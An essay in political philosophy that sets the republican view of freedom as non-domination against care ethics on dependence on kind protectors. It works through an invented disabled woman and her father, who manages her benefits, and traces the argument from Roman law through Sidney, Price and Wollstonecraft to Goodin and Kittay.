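# Kind protectors with unchecked power: the republican objection to benevolent dependence

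## What the objection says

Republicanism, in political philosophy, is a tradition of thought about freedom that began in ancient Rome. Republicans in this sense hold that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. They conclude that someone who depends on a powerful protector is unfree even when the protector is kind, which many readers find harsh. Philosophers have used the argument against slavery, the legal powers of husbands, employers who can fire at will and, recently, AI systems and the firms that run them. Care ethicists, who start from the fact that everybody needs looking after at some time, reply that republicans mistake good relationships for bad ones.

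In one example, Anna is thirty-four and has a disability that makes budgets and official letters hard for her. She lives with her father, who receives her benefits each month. He pays the bills, asks her what she wants, gives her money when she asks for it, and has never spent any of her money on himself. Nobody checks his accounts, and Anna has no office to complain to and nowhere else to live. What, if anything, is wrong with this arrangement?

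Anna is invented, but many people are in a similar position. In the United States, the Social Security Administration, which runs the main public pension and disability schemes, appoints a "representative payee" for anyone it judges unable to manage their benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration Representative Payees* (2025), about 7.7 million people had a payee in the 2024 fiscal year, roughly half of them children, and for more than 85 percent the payee was a relative. Payees must normally account for the money in writing every year, but spouses are exempt, as are parents who live with a disabled adult child, according to the Social Security Administration's *How does your representative payee account for the use of benefits?* (2022). Even these exempt payees must keep records and produce them on request, and the beneficiary can appeal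 against the choice of payee, so they are more accountable than Anna's father, who is assumed to answer to nobody.

### The terms

Anna is a *dependent*, meaning she relies on another agent for something important that she cannot easily get elsewhere. Her father is her *protector*. A protector can also be an institution, a firm or an AI system.

*Interference* means removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option someone has, or credibly threatening to do so. This list comes from *Domination and Subordination* (2026) by Philip Pettit, the leading modern theorist of republican freedom. Anna's father could remove an option by no longer paying for her bus pass. He could replace it with a worse one by paying only if she gave up a friend he disliked. Or he could misrepresent her options by telling her there was no money for a holiday when there was.

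*Unchecked power*, which older writers call arbitrary power, is power that its holder can use at will because nothing forces them to answer to the people it affects. The term describes the terms on which someone holds power, not how well they use it. Anna's father would have unchecked power over her money even if every decision he made about it were sensible.

*Domination* is being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the agent uses it. Pettit's formal version of 1996, which *Digital Domination* (2025) takes up in applying republican ideas to AI, adds that the dominator can interfere "with impunity". Republicans define freedom as *non-domination*, the secure absence of domination. Domination and non-domination both come in degrees. Pettit considers domination a serious complaint only when it affects choices that matter to a decent life in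 one's society, such as managing one's own affairs, moving house or choosing one's company. A daughter would have little to object to if her father could decide only which tea she drank, but if he controlled all her money, he could interfere in most of the choices on Pettit's list.

### The argument

With those terms fixed, the objection has four steps.

1. A dependent's options last only while the protector is willing for the dependent to have them.
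2. To have one's options on those terms is to be unfree.
3. The protector's kindness changes how likely interference is, but it does not change who decides whether interference happens.
4. So the remedy must change the protector's power, and not only the protector's motives.

Anna's options depend on her father's willingness. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) illustrates this kind of dependence with an image from the liberal philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even if every door is open today and Anna can walk through whichever she likes, she does so with the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit calls the doorkeeper's power standby control.

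The objection depends mostly on the claim that such a person is unfree, which republicans defend mainly with examples. One, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, is a slave who gradually learns his master's moods and gets better at staying on his good side, so that the master interferes with him less and less. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the slave would be growing freer even though his legal position hadn't changed. Most people find that hard to accept. Berlin had used a similar argument against the view, which Pettit attributes to Thomas Hobbes, that a person is unfree only when something blocks what he wants to do. On that view, a prisoner could free himself by coming to like prison. Republicans think a person can't free himself by flattering whoever holds power over him, any more than by changing what he wants.

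Such examples count against any account on which freedom depends only on what the powerful actually do. They are weaker evidence that unchecked power is what those accounts leave out, because slavery was wrong in so many ways at once. Jake Zuehl, whom Pettit quotes, describes the wrongness of slavery and caste as "heavily overdetermined". A reader who recoils from the kindly master may be recoiling from the buying and selling of people. Anna's case involves no cruelty or contempt, which makes it a cleaner test but also makes intuitions about it less firm.

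When discussing kindness, republicans often cite Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald forbids his wife almost nothing except macaroons. She has what Pettit calls "free rein", a phrase that *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* discusses, but her husband can still restrict her. Torvald might even regret the power that the law of his time gives him, but he would still have it, and Nora would still need his goodwill to last. Anna likewise needs the lasting goodwill of her father, who did not ask for his position and may well find it a burden.

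Republicans therefore want to make the master less of a master, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. They contrast this with the old "mirror for princes" books, which tried to make rulers into better people. A tribunal that could reverse the father's decisions would reduce his power, as would another acceptable home with someone else to handle the money, but a resolution to behave well would not. Republicans call for both *contestability*, the dependent's ability to challenge a decision before someone who can reverse it, and *exit*, which means leaving for an acceptable alternative.

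Pettit once applied a similar check to himself. In Persuasion's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he recalled his shock at the power he held over students when he began teaching in America. He told them that if they ever thought he had treated them unfairly, an independent examiner would review the matter. This took some decisions out of his hands, which a promise to be fair would not have done. But it works only to the extent that students can insist on an examiner, because if the professor may refuse to call one, they still depend on his kindness.

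None of this makes Anna's father a wrongdoer. Pettit says explicitly that someone can have a complaint of domination even when no one is to blame. The proper target of the complaint may be a bystander, usually the state, that could improve the terms of the relationship but has not.

### Risk, paternalism and loss of ability

The republican objection is that Anna's father is the one who decides. People often hear it as a warning that the protector may turn bad. Those worries are real, since he could fall into debt, remarry or develop a temper. If Anna could be certain that he would never misuse a penny, the worry about risk would disappear but the objection would remain.

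Pettit explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It is possible *that* some stranger will one day get control of Anna's money, and she should worry about this in proportion to how likely it is. It is possible *for* her father to cut her off now, if he chooses. Pettit grants that anyone would worry more as this became more likely. But Anna also has reason for concern because she is already in her father's power, and that reason remains just as strong when he is unlikely to use it.

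The two complaints call for different measures, though the measures overlap. Before the Social Security Administration appoints a payee, it checks for serious criminal convictions and past misuse of benefits, and it interviews the candidate in person where practicable. This screening finds better protectors but does not reduce the power they hold once chosen. Yearly accounts and the possibility of replacement do limit that power. They also make theft less likely, which is probably one reason people treat the two complaints as one.

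Paternalism differs from domination. A paternalist interferes with someone's choices for that person's own good, so the charge of paternalism concerns what the protector does and why. If Anna's father never overruled her, he would not be a paternalist, but he would still dominate her. Paternalism can also occur without domination. In an example of Pettit's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however hard she pleads. When Bob refuses her tonight, he thwarts her wishes for the sake of her health, which looks paternalistic. But he does not dominate her, because she set the terms and can end them by tomorrow evening.

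A third complaint is that dependence weakens people. If Anna never handles money, she may never learn to, and whatever skill she has may fade. This claim about effects could be false, since a patient father might teach her more about budgeting than she would have learned alone. Pettit also separates lack of capacity from domination. Someone whom illness has left unable to take an option is not a candidate for freedom in that choice, because the question of whether another person controls a choice arises only where one could otherwise make it. Anna can decide whom to visit and what to wear, and her father's power bears on her freedom in choices like these. Each condition can still contribute to the other. Pettit notes that infirmity and ill health can leave people open to the control of others.

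### The care-based view

The *care-based view* judges a relationship of dependence mainly by how well and how attentively the protector meets the dependent's needs. In its strongest form, it starts from the fact that everyone depends on others at some point, and some people depend deeply on others from birth to death. They need someone who notices that Anna has gone quiet this week, or that she agrees to anything when she is tired. That kind of attention takes judgement and can't be written into a rulebook, so power over the dependent comes with the work. Kittay (2020) observes in *The ethics of care* that carers directly control the small details of another person's life. Anyone trusted to clean a wound could infect it. If merely having this ability offends against freedom, then every carer commits the offence, and republican theory misses what Anna has reason to fear, which is neglect or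 theft. Robert Goodin's *vulnerability principle*, that we owe special protection to those most vulnerable to our actions and choices, implies that her father's power gives him a heavier duty towards her. On the care-based view, if he does that duty well, she has nothing left to complain of.

If Anna had to choose between her father and a carefully audited stranger with forty other clients, she would probably choose her father, and she would probably be right. Republicans can agree, because they do not hold that non-domination is the only good. They reply that a relationship can be valuable as a whole even if some parts of it are not, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes about parents and children. The law once gave parents almost complete power over their children. Children's rights reduced that power, and few people think family life was better before. So the fair comparison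 is between Anna's home as it is and the same home, with the same father and the same affection, where she also has someone to appeal to.

One reply open to defenders of care is that the appeal would add nothing of value so long as the father never abuses his power. The deepest disagreement here is over whether merely having power over someone makes that person less free. *Domination and Freedom* reduces the whole quarrel between liberals and republicans to this question. Republicans say it does. Critics fear that if a persuasive man dominates a gullible neighbour just because he could talk her out of her savings, then domination is everywhere and hardly worth complaining about. Some republicans answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), that what counts is what a person can do without penalty, so a law against fraud or abuse already removes much of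 the domination.

The other way to resist the objection is to deny that one can add the check without changing anything else. A father who must justify each purchase to an inspector may grow cautious and buy what looks reasonable on paper instead of what his daughter Anna likes. He may also resent the suspicion. Or he may hardly notice, and Anna may speak up more at home because she knows she could speak up elsewhere. Which of these happens is an empirical question that neither theory can settle.

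Some people could not use a check even if they had one. Anna could complain if there were anyone to hear her, but an infant or a man with advanced dementia could not. Someone else could complain for them, but that person would also have power over them and would need watching too. Pettit limits the ideal of a free society to its "adult, able-minded, relatively permanent residents", which leaves out many of the people for whom care matters most.

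Exit raises a similar difficulty even for dependents who can speak for themselves. Being able to leave protects a dependent only if what they would lose is bearable, and Anna would lose her home along with her bookkeeper. The American exemption from yearly accounts covers households much like hers. It may rest on trust in families or on the expense of the paperwork, but it applies to the payees whose spending outsiders are least likely to see and whom a dependent would find it hardest to leave.

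## The kind master from Roman law to the 1790s

The idea that a kind protector can still leave someone unfree comes from Roman slavery. The Romans called a slave's master his *dominus*, the word behind "domination", and as Pettit points out, they counted a slave as wholly unfree however much latitude his master gave him. Some masters gave a lot. In his second-century AD law textbook, *Gai Institutiones*, the jurist Gaius mentions slaves called cashiers, who managed money for their owners. A cashier might handle large sums unsupervised, but whatever he acquired belonged to his owner.

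By Gaius's time owners could no longer treat slaves entirely as they liked. The emperor Antoninus had made killing one's own slave as punishable as killing someone else's. He had also ordered owners to sell slaves who fled to a temple or a statue of the emperor and could prove that their treatment was intolerably cruel. These slaves therefore had some contestability and even a kind of exit, though only to another master. Gaius never questions owners' rights over their slaves, but he approves of both rules because people ought not to misuse their rights, and he compares them to the rule that stops spendthrifts from managing their own fortunes.

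Free people could be in someone's power too. Gaius divides people into free and slave, then divides them again into those who are independent and those who are subject to a superior. A father had power over his legitimate children, however old they were, usually until he died. In law he could transfer a son or daughter by the same ceremony of imaginary sale that he used for a slave, with five witnesses, a bronze ingot and scales, though by Gaius's day fathers did this almost only to set the child free. A wife could come under her husband's "hand", which gave her the legal position of his daughter. In early Rome this happened automatically after a year of living together, unless she spent three nights a year away from his house. A wife in this position could force her husband to release her by sending notice of divorce, but a daughter could not force her father to release her.

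Roman women with neither a father nor a husband over them had guardians. When a father died leaving a guardian for his son and daughter, the guardianship ended for the son at puberty but continued for the daughter, because earlier Romans had thought that even grown women needed a guardian on account of their "levity of disposition". Becoming a mother or a Vestal virgin could release her. A Roman woman's protector was therefore usually also the man with legal power over her, and the stated reason for his power was that she needed protection.

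These rules fit the republican argument less neatly than slavery does. A grown son in his father's power was still a free man, so Roman lawyers did not think that every kind of subjection to someone else's will took away a person's freedom. The broader claim came from politics. In *Philippics, 8.12*, from 43 BC, Cicero asked the senator Calenus, who wanted peace with Mark Antony, whether he called slavery peace. Cicero told him that slavery is wretched even under a master who is not a tyrant, because the master could be one if he chose. In the same speech he praised earlier Romans for fighting to win an empire as well as to stay free, so he did not object to Romans being masters of others.

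In sixteenth-century France, Étienne de La Boétie gave a slightly different reason in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He wrote that nobody can be sure a master will be kind, since the master can be cruel whenever he pleases. His argument concerned risk, whereas Cicero objected to the power itself. The English republicans used both arguments, often on the same page.

### Sidney on the gentle master

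Algernon Sidney, an earl's son who had fought for Parliament in the English Civil War, wrote his *Discourses Concerning Government* in the early 1680s against Sir Robert Filmer. Filmer had argued that kings hold the power of fathers and that no law binds them. He added that they hold this power only for the good of their subjects and to preserve their subjects' liberty, so he was defending a benevolent protector.

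Sidney replied that liberty consists solely in "an independency upon the Will of another", and that a slave is someone who has his person and goods only at his master's will. If the English held their rights by the king's grace, he joked, their ancestors should have added a clause to Magna Carta keeping it in force only as long as the king liked. Cruelty makes one servitude more miserable than another, but Sidney insisted that a man who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is still a slave.

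Sidney considers the obvious reply that liberty is no more desirable than serving a gentle master, which a Roman poet had said to flatter a good emperor. He answers that this works as a compliment only because servitude is so bad that nothing but a very good master could make up for it. He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the comforts of serving a wise and good man do balance the loss of liberty. Even then liberty has been lost, contrary to Filmer's claim that the king's power preserved it. This position is more careful than the remark about the gentlest man suggests, because it lets a dependent be better off on the whole and still unfree.

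Sidney then argues that relying on a good ruler is risky. Good rulers can have bad heirs. Rehoboam succeeded Solomon, and the prophet Samuel's sons had none of his integrity. Even the best rulers make mistakes and have passions, so they should not be judges in their own cause. Good treatment also doesn't prove goodwill. In a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Algernon Sidney on how the absolute state treats its people like cattle*, he says that princes look after nations as graziers look after herds, and that a careful grazier still sends his animals to slaughter when the price is right.

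Sidney's remedy was law made by consent and administered by officers who had to answer for how they applied it. Filmer had argued that laws are rigid, so someone must stand above them to show mercy, an argument defenders of care would recognise. Sidney agreed that somebody should soften the law in hard cases, but he gave the job to juries and judges. Jurors swore an oath and could be charged with perjury. Judges swore to do justice whatever letters the king sent them, and could forfeit their lives and property if they did not.

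Sidney argued in his *Discourses* that in a dispute between a ruler and his people, one side has to judge its own case, so the question is whether the Romans should have judged Tarquin, their last king, or Tarquin the Romans. He wrote approvingly of a marble gallows in Venice reserved for executing dukes who had broken the law. Where courts could not hold a ruler to account, he defended revolt. The government seized his manuscript in 1683 and tried him for treason, a charge that required two witnesses. It had only one, so the judge accepted the manuscript as the second, ruling that "to write is to act". Sidney was executed that year.

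### Price's exception

Richard Price, a dissenting minister who took the side of the American colonists, used the argument against Parliament. In *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty* (1776), he wrote that to be free is to be guided by one's own will, and that to be guided by another's is servitude. The next year, in *Additional Observations on the Nature and Value of Civil Liberty*, he distinguished a free government from one "under which freedom is enjoyed". A despot's subjects might live much as they pleased, but only as long as the despot remained mild. Price wrote that private people under the power of masters are not free either, "however equitably and kindly they may be treated". He also held that a colony with a free constitution of its own was not free if another state could suspend that constitution at its discretion.

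He explained this by comparing freedom with virtue. Good deeds make a person virtuous only if they come from a settled, reliable character. In the same way, a people that happens not to be oppressed is free only if nobody has the power to take its liberty away.

Price then makes an exception for men "on whose superior wisdom and goodness we might absolutely depend". If such men existed, they could not have too much power, and love of liberty itself would drive people to put themselves under their direction. Price thinks God governs like this, and that being subject to God is the same as complete freedom. But he thinks no human being comes close, because power intoxicates people and they nearly always abuse it.

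Perhaps this is consistent with what Price says about kind masters because a kind master could turn cruel tomorrow, whereas God, as Price understood him, could not. If so, the trouble with masters is insecurity, and a master whose goodness was guaranteed would leave his dependents free. That is a large concession, because it means giving up the objection that a master, however reliable his kindness, still decides for his dependents.

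Price also has arguments that don't depend on risk. He says that a benefactor has earned gratitude but has not become anyone's master, and may not decide what he is owed in return. Greater strength, knowledge or property gives a man influence but no authority. Price also thinks that living at another's will degrades people, who spend their lives looking up to "a poor creature who is their master". These objections concern equality and character, and they might apply even to a very wise ruler. Price never says whether they would apply to a perfect ruler, who would not be a "poor creature".

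Price's remedy for a nation was to have everyone represented by people who were freely elected, served short terms, answered to their constituents and took orders from nobody else. In private service, he thought a man who hired himself out on agreed terms was using his liberty, because he could always leave for another employer. Price wrote as if this were generally true, but a servant with no savings, in a village with one big house, might have had nowhere else to go.

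### Wollstonecraft and the good husband

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Romans had separate words for the power of the state, *imperium*, and the power of private masters, *dominium*. Sidney and Price were mostly concerned with the state. Mary Wollstonecraft, who knew Price and had defended him in print, applied the argument to marriage.

Like Roman law, English law at the time gave a wife a protector by putting her in her husband's power. It treated the couple as one person, and her earnings belonged to him. The jurist William Blackstone, whom Price cites in support of self-government, wrote that a wife acted under her husband's "wing, protection, and cover" and that most of her legal disabilities were for her own benefit.

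In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), Wollstonecraft imagines a wife who was brought up to obey and is lucky enough to marry a sensible man, who guides her without letting her feel that she is subject to him. When he dies, she is left with a large family and has never learned to judge anything for herself. His kindness did not prepare her for this, and may even have hidden the problem. The example is about the risk of dependence, and also about what living under her husband's direction did to her while he was alive and kind.

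Wollstonecraft thought that dependence does deep damage to a woman's character. A woman who lives by a man's favour has to keep it, so she learns to please him and to manage him by cunning. Men then cite her cunning and frivolity as proof that she needs a master, but Wollstonecraft argued that having a master causes these faults. She wrote that nobody can be generous without owning anything or virtuous without being free.

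As remedies, Wollstonecraft proposed that boys and girls go to day schools together at public expense, and that women be able to study medicine, run businesses and support themselves. She thought a wife should not depend on her husband's generosity while he lived or after his death, and that the civil law should protect her as an individual. She also suggested, expecting people to laugh, that women should have representatives in government. She left a fuller discussion of the law for a second volume, which she never wrote, but her unfinished novel *Maria*, published in 1798, is about a husband who has his wife locked in a madhouse to get her money.

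### Who counted as independent

Wollstonecraft wanted to make dependents independent, while much of the republican tradition preferred to keep them out of politics. Sidney thought it absurd that the wisdom of experienced men should depend on the will of "women, children and fools". Price wanted a vote for "every independent agent" and explained that people are equal once they are grown up, able to acquire property and in charge of their own conduct. He may have meant natural ability, but anyone who read this as a legal test could use it to exclude wives, who failed it because of the law itself. Price also said that civil government leaves existing relations of subordination unchanged, including those between parents and children and those that come from voluntary service.

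Republican premises can lead to denying servants the vote with little help from the prejudices of the time. Price required representatives to be free because a representative who takes orders from someone else is only that person's instrument. The same can be said of voters. If a servant must vote as his master tells him, giving the servant a vote gives the master a second one. Blackstone defended the property qualification for voting on this ground, saying that it excluded people so poor that they were thought to have no will of their own. The argument is right that the servant is dependent, but without a vote he has even less protection against his master. A secret ballot would have dealt with the problem without excluding him.

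Making everyone independent is difficult, however, because some people's independence depended on the work of others. Even Wollstonecraft's picture of a happy, self-respecting mother includes a servant girl to do the rougher housework.

### Skinner's recovery of the idea

Quentin Skinner, a British historian of political thought, did much to revive this idea of freedom, first in *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998) and most recently in *Liberty as Independence* (2025). According to Richard Bourke's review, *Finding Freedom*, the new book's central claim is that from Roman times to the eighteenth century, Europeans mainly understood liberty as independence, and that after the American and French revolutions they came to see it as the absence of restraint.

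According to Samuel Moyn's *Free From What?* (2025), Skinner dates the change in Britain to a period of less than twenty years, from the late 1770s to the 1790s. He denies that the growth of commerce explains it, since the idea of liberty as being left alone was already much older. He gives a political explanation instead. If liberty means being left alone, an enlightened despot who interferes little may leave his subjects freer than an elected assembly would, and this suited people who wanted to protect persons and property without giving the masses a share in power. Skinner thinks something was lost, because women and workers can be dependent even when nobody coerces them, and leaving a husband or an employer is often "dangerous or impracticable".

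The history is useful, but it cannot settle the argument about kind protectors. Liberty as non-interference could be the better account of freedom even if people adopted it for bad reasons. Moyn also complains that Skinner's ideal recalls an ancient world of proud masters who were independent because women and slaves were not. That fairly describes many who held the ideal, though Wollstonecraft had already used the ideal against such men.

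Skinner's word "independence" can suggest that a free person needs nobody. For that reason Pettit prefers "independency", the word Sidney used, by which he means only not depending on another person's will. On this view Anna can need help with every official letter for the rest of her life and be no less free, as long as the help does not come with unchecked power over her. Republicans therefore do not condemn all dependence, but choosing a better word does not show how far the help can be separated from the power.

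## The case for protection and care, 1982 to 1999

Wollstonecraft's dependents could have run their own lives if the law and their upbringing had let them. In the 1980s and 1990s, writers, many of them feminists, began instead with people who could not, such as infants, the dying and people with severe intellectual disabilities. Someone has to wash and feed them, and whoever does so has power over them. These writers were mostly attacking moral philosophers' common habit of treating agreements between independent adults as the model for every duty. They were not answering the republicans, whose modern revival had hardly started, though later care theorists did criticise Pettit by name.

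### Care between unequals

The psychologist Carol Gilligan wrote *In a Different Voice* (1982) after disagreeing with her mentor, Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg held that people mature morally as they move towards universal principles, and girls scored lower than boys on his scale. In one of his test stories, the wife of a man called Heinz will die without a drug that the local druggist has overpriced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* retells two children's answers. Jake treated the story as a maths problem in which life outweighs property, so Heinz should steal the drug. Amy worried that Heinz would go to prison and leave his wife in a new predicament. She was confident that once the druggist understood the situation, he would work something out with Heinz.

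Gilligan saw Amy's answer not as immature but as a different way of thinking about morality, in which the main task is to keep relationships going and mend them when they break. A republican would notice that Amy's plan makes the wife's life depend on what the druggist decides, with no other way to save her if talking to him fails.

In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings described what a good carer does as "engrossment", which means taking in the other person's situation on that person's own terms and setting one's own wishes aside. She rejected universal rules because what someone needs depends on who they are and what is happening to them. Engrossment protects dependents to some extent, since a father who was attending to his daughter in this way would see that she hated her new day centre. But this protection depends entirely on the carer. The political theorist Joan Tronto was warier, and by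 1994 she had made awareness of the potential for abuse part of good care.

Some feminists thought care ethics was a mistake. In 1990 Bill Puka and Claudia Card argued that it was a "slave morality", Nietzsche's term for a code in which oppressed people turn the habits of subservience into virtues. Wollstonecraft had similarly said that women learned to please because they had to. The philosopher Eva Kittay, a leading defender of care, replies in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (2011) that people in a subordinate position may have noticed something valuable that everyone else missed. Both views could be right, because women may have learned to be attentive when they had no choice, and the people they looked after may still have needed the attention.

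### Why the duty falls on whoever can help

Robert Goodin, a political theorist, defended protection without appealing to a special moral voice. Philosophers had usually held that people have special duties to family, friends and clients because they have taken on those duties. In his 1985 article *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, Goodin objected that this account makes the range of such duties too narrow, because people make commitments to only a few others. He developed an alternative, the vulnerability principle, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* the same year. It holds that a person has a special responsibility to protect the interests of others to the extent that they are especially vulnerable to, or dependent on, that person's choices and actions.

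Goodin argued for the principle from duties that nearly everyone accepts. In a passage quoted in the commentary *Parental Responsibility*, he said that society decides who will look after a child, usually the biological parents, but that the duties come from the child's vulnerability, whoever is chosen. He argued that even in marriage, which seems to fit the traditional view better because spouses choose each other, the choice explains only how the duties began. The duties themselves reflect how far each spouse has put their money, feelings and safety in the other's power.

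Goodin reasoned that if duties to children and spouses come from their vulnerability, then similarly vulnerable strangers have a similar claim, and a welfare state is one way to meet it. In *Defending the Welfare State* (1986), an exchange with Goodin, Jeffrey Obler denied that duties to needy strangers and duties to relatives have the same source.

Goodin argues that people are always vulnerable to someone in particular and in some particular respect. Anna, for example, is vulnerable to her father financially and to her doctor medically. Either can harm her by failing to act as well as by acting, so the idea of vulnerability covers neglect, which the republican idea of interference largely leaves out. This is an advantage when the dependent person relies on others for food.

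The duty then falls most heavily on whoever can help most. Goodin wrote that need is only half of what matters, and that the crucial factor in imposing a duty is "your special ability to help". *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay that builds on his book, gives the example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. A nurse on board has a stronger duty to act than a philosopher who has never learned resuscitation, though neither promised the passenger anything. Lawmakers and scholars have since used similar reasoning to propose duties of care for technology firms.

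Vulnerability doesn't always settle who should act. If ten strong swimmers are on a beach, a drowning man's vulnerability gives all ten a reason to help but doesn't single out one of them. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* makes this objection and concludes that Goodin may have overstated what vulnerability can explain by itself. A promise or a lifeguard's contract is useful because it lets everyone know in advance who is responsible.

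Protectors can also misjudge who is vulnerable and how. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds warn in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* that wrongly identifying someone as especially vulnerable leads to paternalistic protection. If Anna's family concludes from her trouble with budgets that she is vulnerable in general, they may start choosing her friends as well.

Goodin and the republicans begin from much the same fact, that one person can decide how another's life goes. Republicans infer that the weaker person has a complaint, while Goodin infers that the stronger person has a duty, and both can be right. The duty falls on Anna's father and also on the officials who could supervise him and don't, because she is vulnerable to their choices too. Pettit reaches a similar conclusion from the republican side when he says that a complaint of domination may properly be against the state.

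### When a dependency is open to exploitation

Goodin did not approve of every dependency in which the stronger party behaves well. He argued that a dependency is open to exploitation only if four conditions all hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1988 version, paraphrased here:

1. The relationship is unequal, with one party in a superior position.
2. The weaker party needs something that the stronger party supplies.
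3. The weaker party depends on that particular supplier for it.
4. The stronger party has discretionary control over the supply.

Heinz's druggist meets all four conditions, assuming nobody else sells the drug. A second druggist in town would remove the third, and a law fixing the price and requiring Heinz's druggist to sell would remove most of the fourth.

Anna's father also meets them all. The fourth is the most interesting in her case, because the welfare state gives her a legal right to her benefits and no official may withhold them on a whim, but her father has discretion over the money once it reaches him.

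Since all four conditions are necessary, removing any one is enough. Removing the third means giving the dependent somewhere else to go, and one way to weaken the fourth is to let someone overrule the supplier. These two remedies correspond roughly to exit and contestability. Goodin published the conditions eight years before Pettit's formal definition of domination.

It is less clear whether Goodin objected to the power itself or to the likelihood that someone would abuse it. His four conditions don't mention motives or probabilities, so a saint with sole discretionary control over something you need meets them just as a swindler does. That suggests he objected to the power. But he defined exploitation as wrongful *behaviour* that violates the norm of protecting the vulnerable, and a dependency is exploitable because it leaves room for that behaviour. If Anna could be certain that her father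 would never exploit her, her dependency would still meet all four conditions, but it is hard to see which of her interests would be unprotected. One could answer that she has an interest in not living at his discretion, but that would make Goodin a republican, which the vulnerability principle doesn't require.

Goodin seems, then, to have used a test of power because he was worried about abuse. Concern about abuse and concern about unchecked power itself often call for the same reforms, but they differ when a check is burdensome and the protector is very reliable. Suppose a yearly inspection would upset Anna, take up a week of her father's time and almost certainly find nothing. Goodin's principle gives little reason to insist on it. A republican might also decide that the inspection isn't worth the trouble, but would still count Anna's lack of freedom as a loss.

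### Unequal power and its illegitimate use

Goodin's remedies suit dependencies that people can rearrange, but Kittay has written mostly about unavoidable ones. In 2011 she described her daughter Sesha, then forty, who cannot speak, read, write or walk without help, and who loves music, bathing and company. Sesha would still need other people's help if she had a second supplier or a legal right.

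In *Women, Welfare, and a Public Ethic of Care* (1997), Kittay used "inevitable dependencies" to mean those that result from human development, disease, disability and decline. She called the person who needs care the "charge" and the person who provides it, paid or unpaid, the "dependency worker". Her book *Love's Labor* (1999) is the fullest statement of the view. In 2002 Kittay summarised its thesis as the claim that dependency is an integral part of human life rather than an exception.

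Kittay also noticed a second dependency that arises from the first. A woman who cares full-time for a child or a disabled adult has trouble earning a living, so she must rely on someone else, typically a husband or the state, to support her. She would support herself if she weren't doing this work, so Kittay calls her dependency structural, and says that within the traditional family it exposes her to exploitation and abuse. Kittay's remedy in *Love's Labor* is public support for everyone who does such work, on the model of unemployment benefit or compensation for injured workers. A republican could accept nearly all of this, because a carer with her own income does not have to please her husband to be supported.

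Kittay disagrees with republicans about what counts as domination. In *Love's Labor* she distinguishes it from inequality of power. Power is bound to be unequal when one person can't manage without another, but she thinks care under those conditions can still be just. It becomes domination when the power is used illegitimately, against the interests of the person subject to it. Pettit holds that unchecked power is already domination, however its holder behaves. So Kittay and Pettit could agree about everything that happens in a household and still disagree about whether anyone in it is dominated.

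Neither of them objects to inequality as such. A nurse may have far more power than her patient without dominating him in Pettit's sense, provided she has to answer for what she does. Martha Fineman, a legal theorist whose work on dependency Kittay cites, argues similarly in *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality*. The relationship between parent and child, for instance, is in her view naturally and desirably unequal, so the law must define its limits carefully. The dispute is about what makes unequal power acceptable, and in particular whether using it well is enough.

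Anna's father is a fair test, because nobody checks his power and he has never abused it. On Kittay's distinction, he has great power, uses it legitimately and dominates nobody. In its favour, this verdict separates him from a father who steals. To someone in Sesha's position, hardly anything matters more than whether the person lifting her out of the bath is gentle. Republicans can call rough handling a further wrong on top of domination, but their central concept, unlike Kittay's, doesn't distinguish rough care from gentle care.

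Suppose Anna's father stops paying for her weekly trip to see a friend because he sincerely thinks the friend is bad for her, and Anna disagrees. On Kittay's definition, whether this is domination depends on whether it goes against Anna's interests and whether his purpose is legitimate. If nobody can review his decision, he in effect answers those questions himself. Kittay's distinction therefore needs someone other than the carer to apply it, at least when the charge has a view of her own, though this doesn't show that an unused power makes Anna unfree.

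Kittay herself comes close to the republican complaint when she writes that the control carers have can be oppressive, and that people experience it as an affront to their dignity when it turns them into supplicants. Having to ask is humiliating even when a kind carer grants every request. Kittay puts much of the blame on the stigma attached to dependence in societies that treat independence as normal. She hopes affection can turn washing and dressing into occasions for trust.

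Disability activists have often wanted something different. Kittay quotes Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, for whom independence means making one's own decisions rather than doing everything physically alone. This is very close to Pettit's "independency". Kittay objects that this ideal leaves out people like Sesha, for whom making choices is difficult or impossible, and that it can reduce the carer to an instrument of someone else's will. Republicans ought to take the second objection seriously, since an assistant whose employer can order her about and dismiss her at will is also dominated. The first objection applies to Sesha but not to Anna, who knows which friend she wants to see.

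### Trust, and what checking would cost

The moral philosopher Annette Baier explained why people hand over such power. They cannot look after everything they value by themselves, and anyone well placed to look after a thing is also well placed to damage it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) she defined trust, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She later clarified, in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), that "accepted" did not imply a decision. An infant, for example, trusts its mother without having agreed to.

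Baier distinguished trust from reliance. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to set their clocks, but they could not have accused him of letting them down if he had overslept. Trust involves counting on someone's goodwill. It also involves giving that person some discretion, because the truster can't foresee everything that will need doing. If you send a child to post a letter and the postbox is sealed, you trust him to bring the letter home rather than leave it on top. People usually understand the limits of this discretion without spelling them out. For example, a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has exceeded them, even if he meant well.

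Discretion is also Goodin's fourth condition. It leaves a dependent open to exploitation, but it also lets a protector respond to needs nobody had thought of. Baier wrote that the special danger of trust is harm one hasn't noticed yet, since a person with discretion can pass off ill will as an honest mistake. But she thought one cannot have the benefits of discretion without running that risk.

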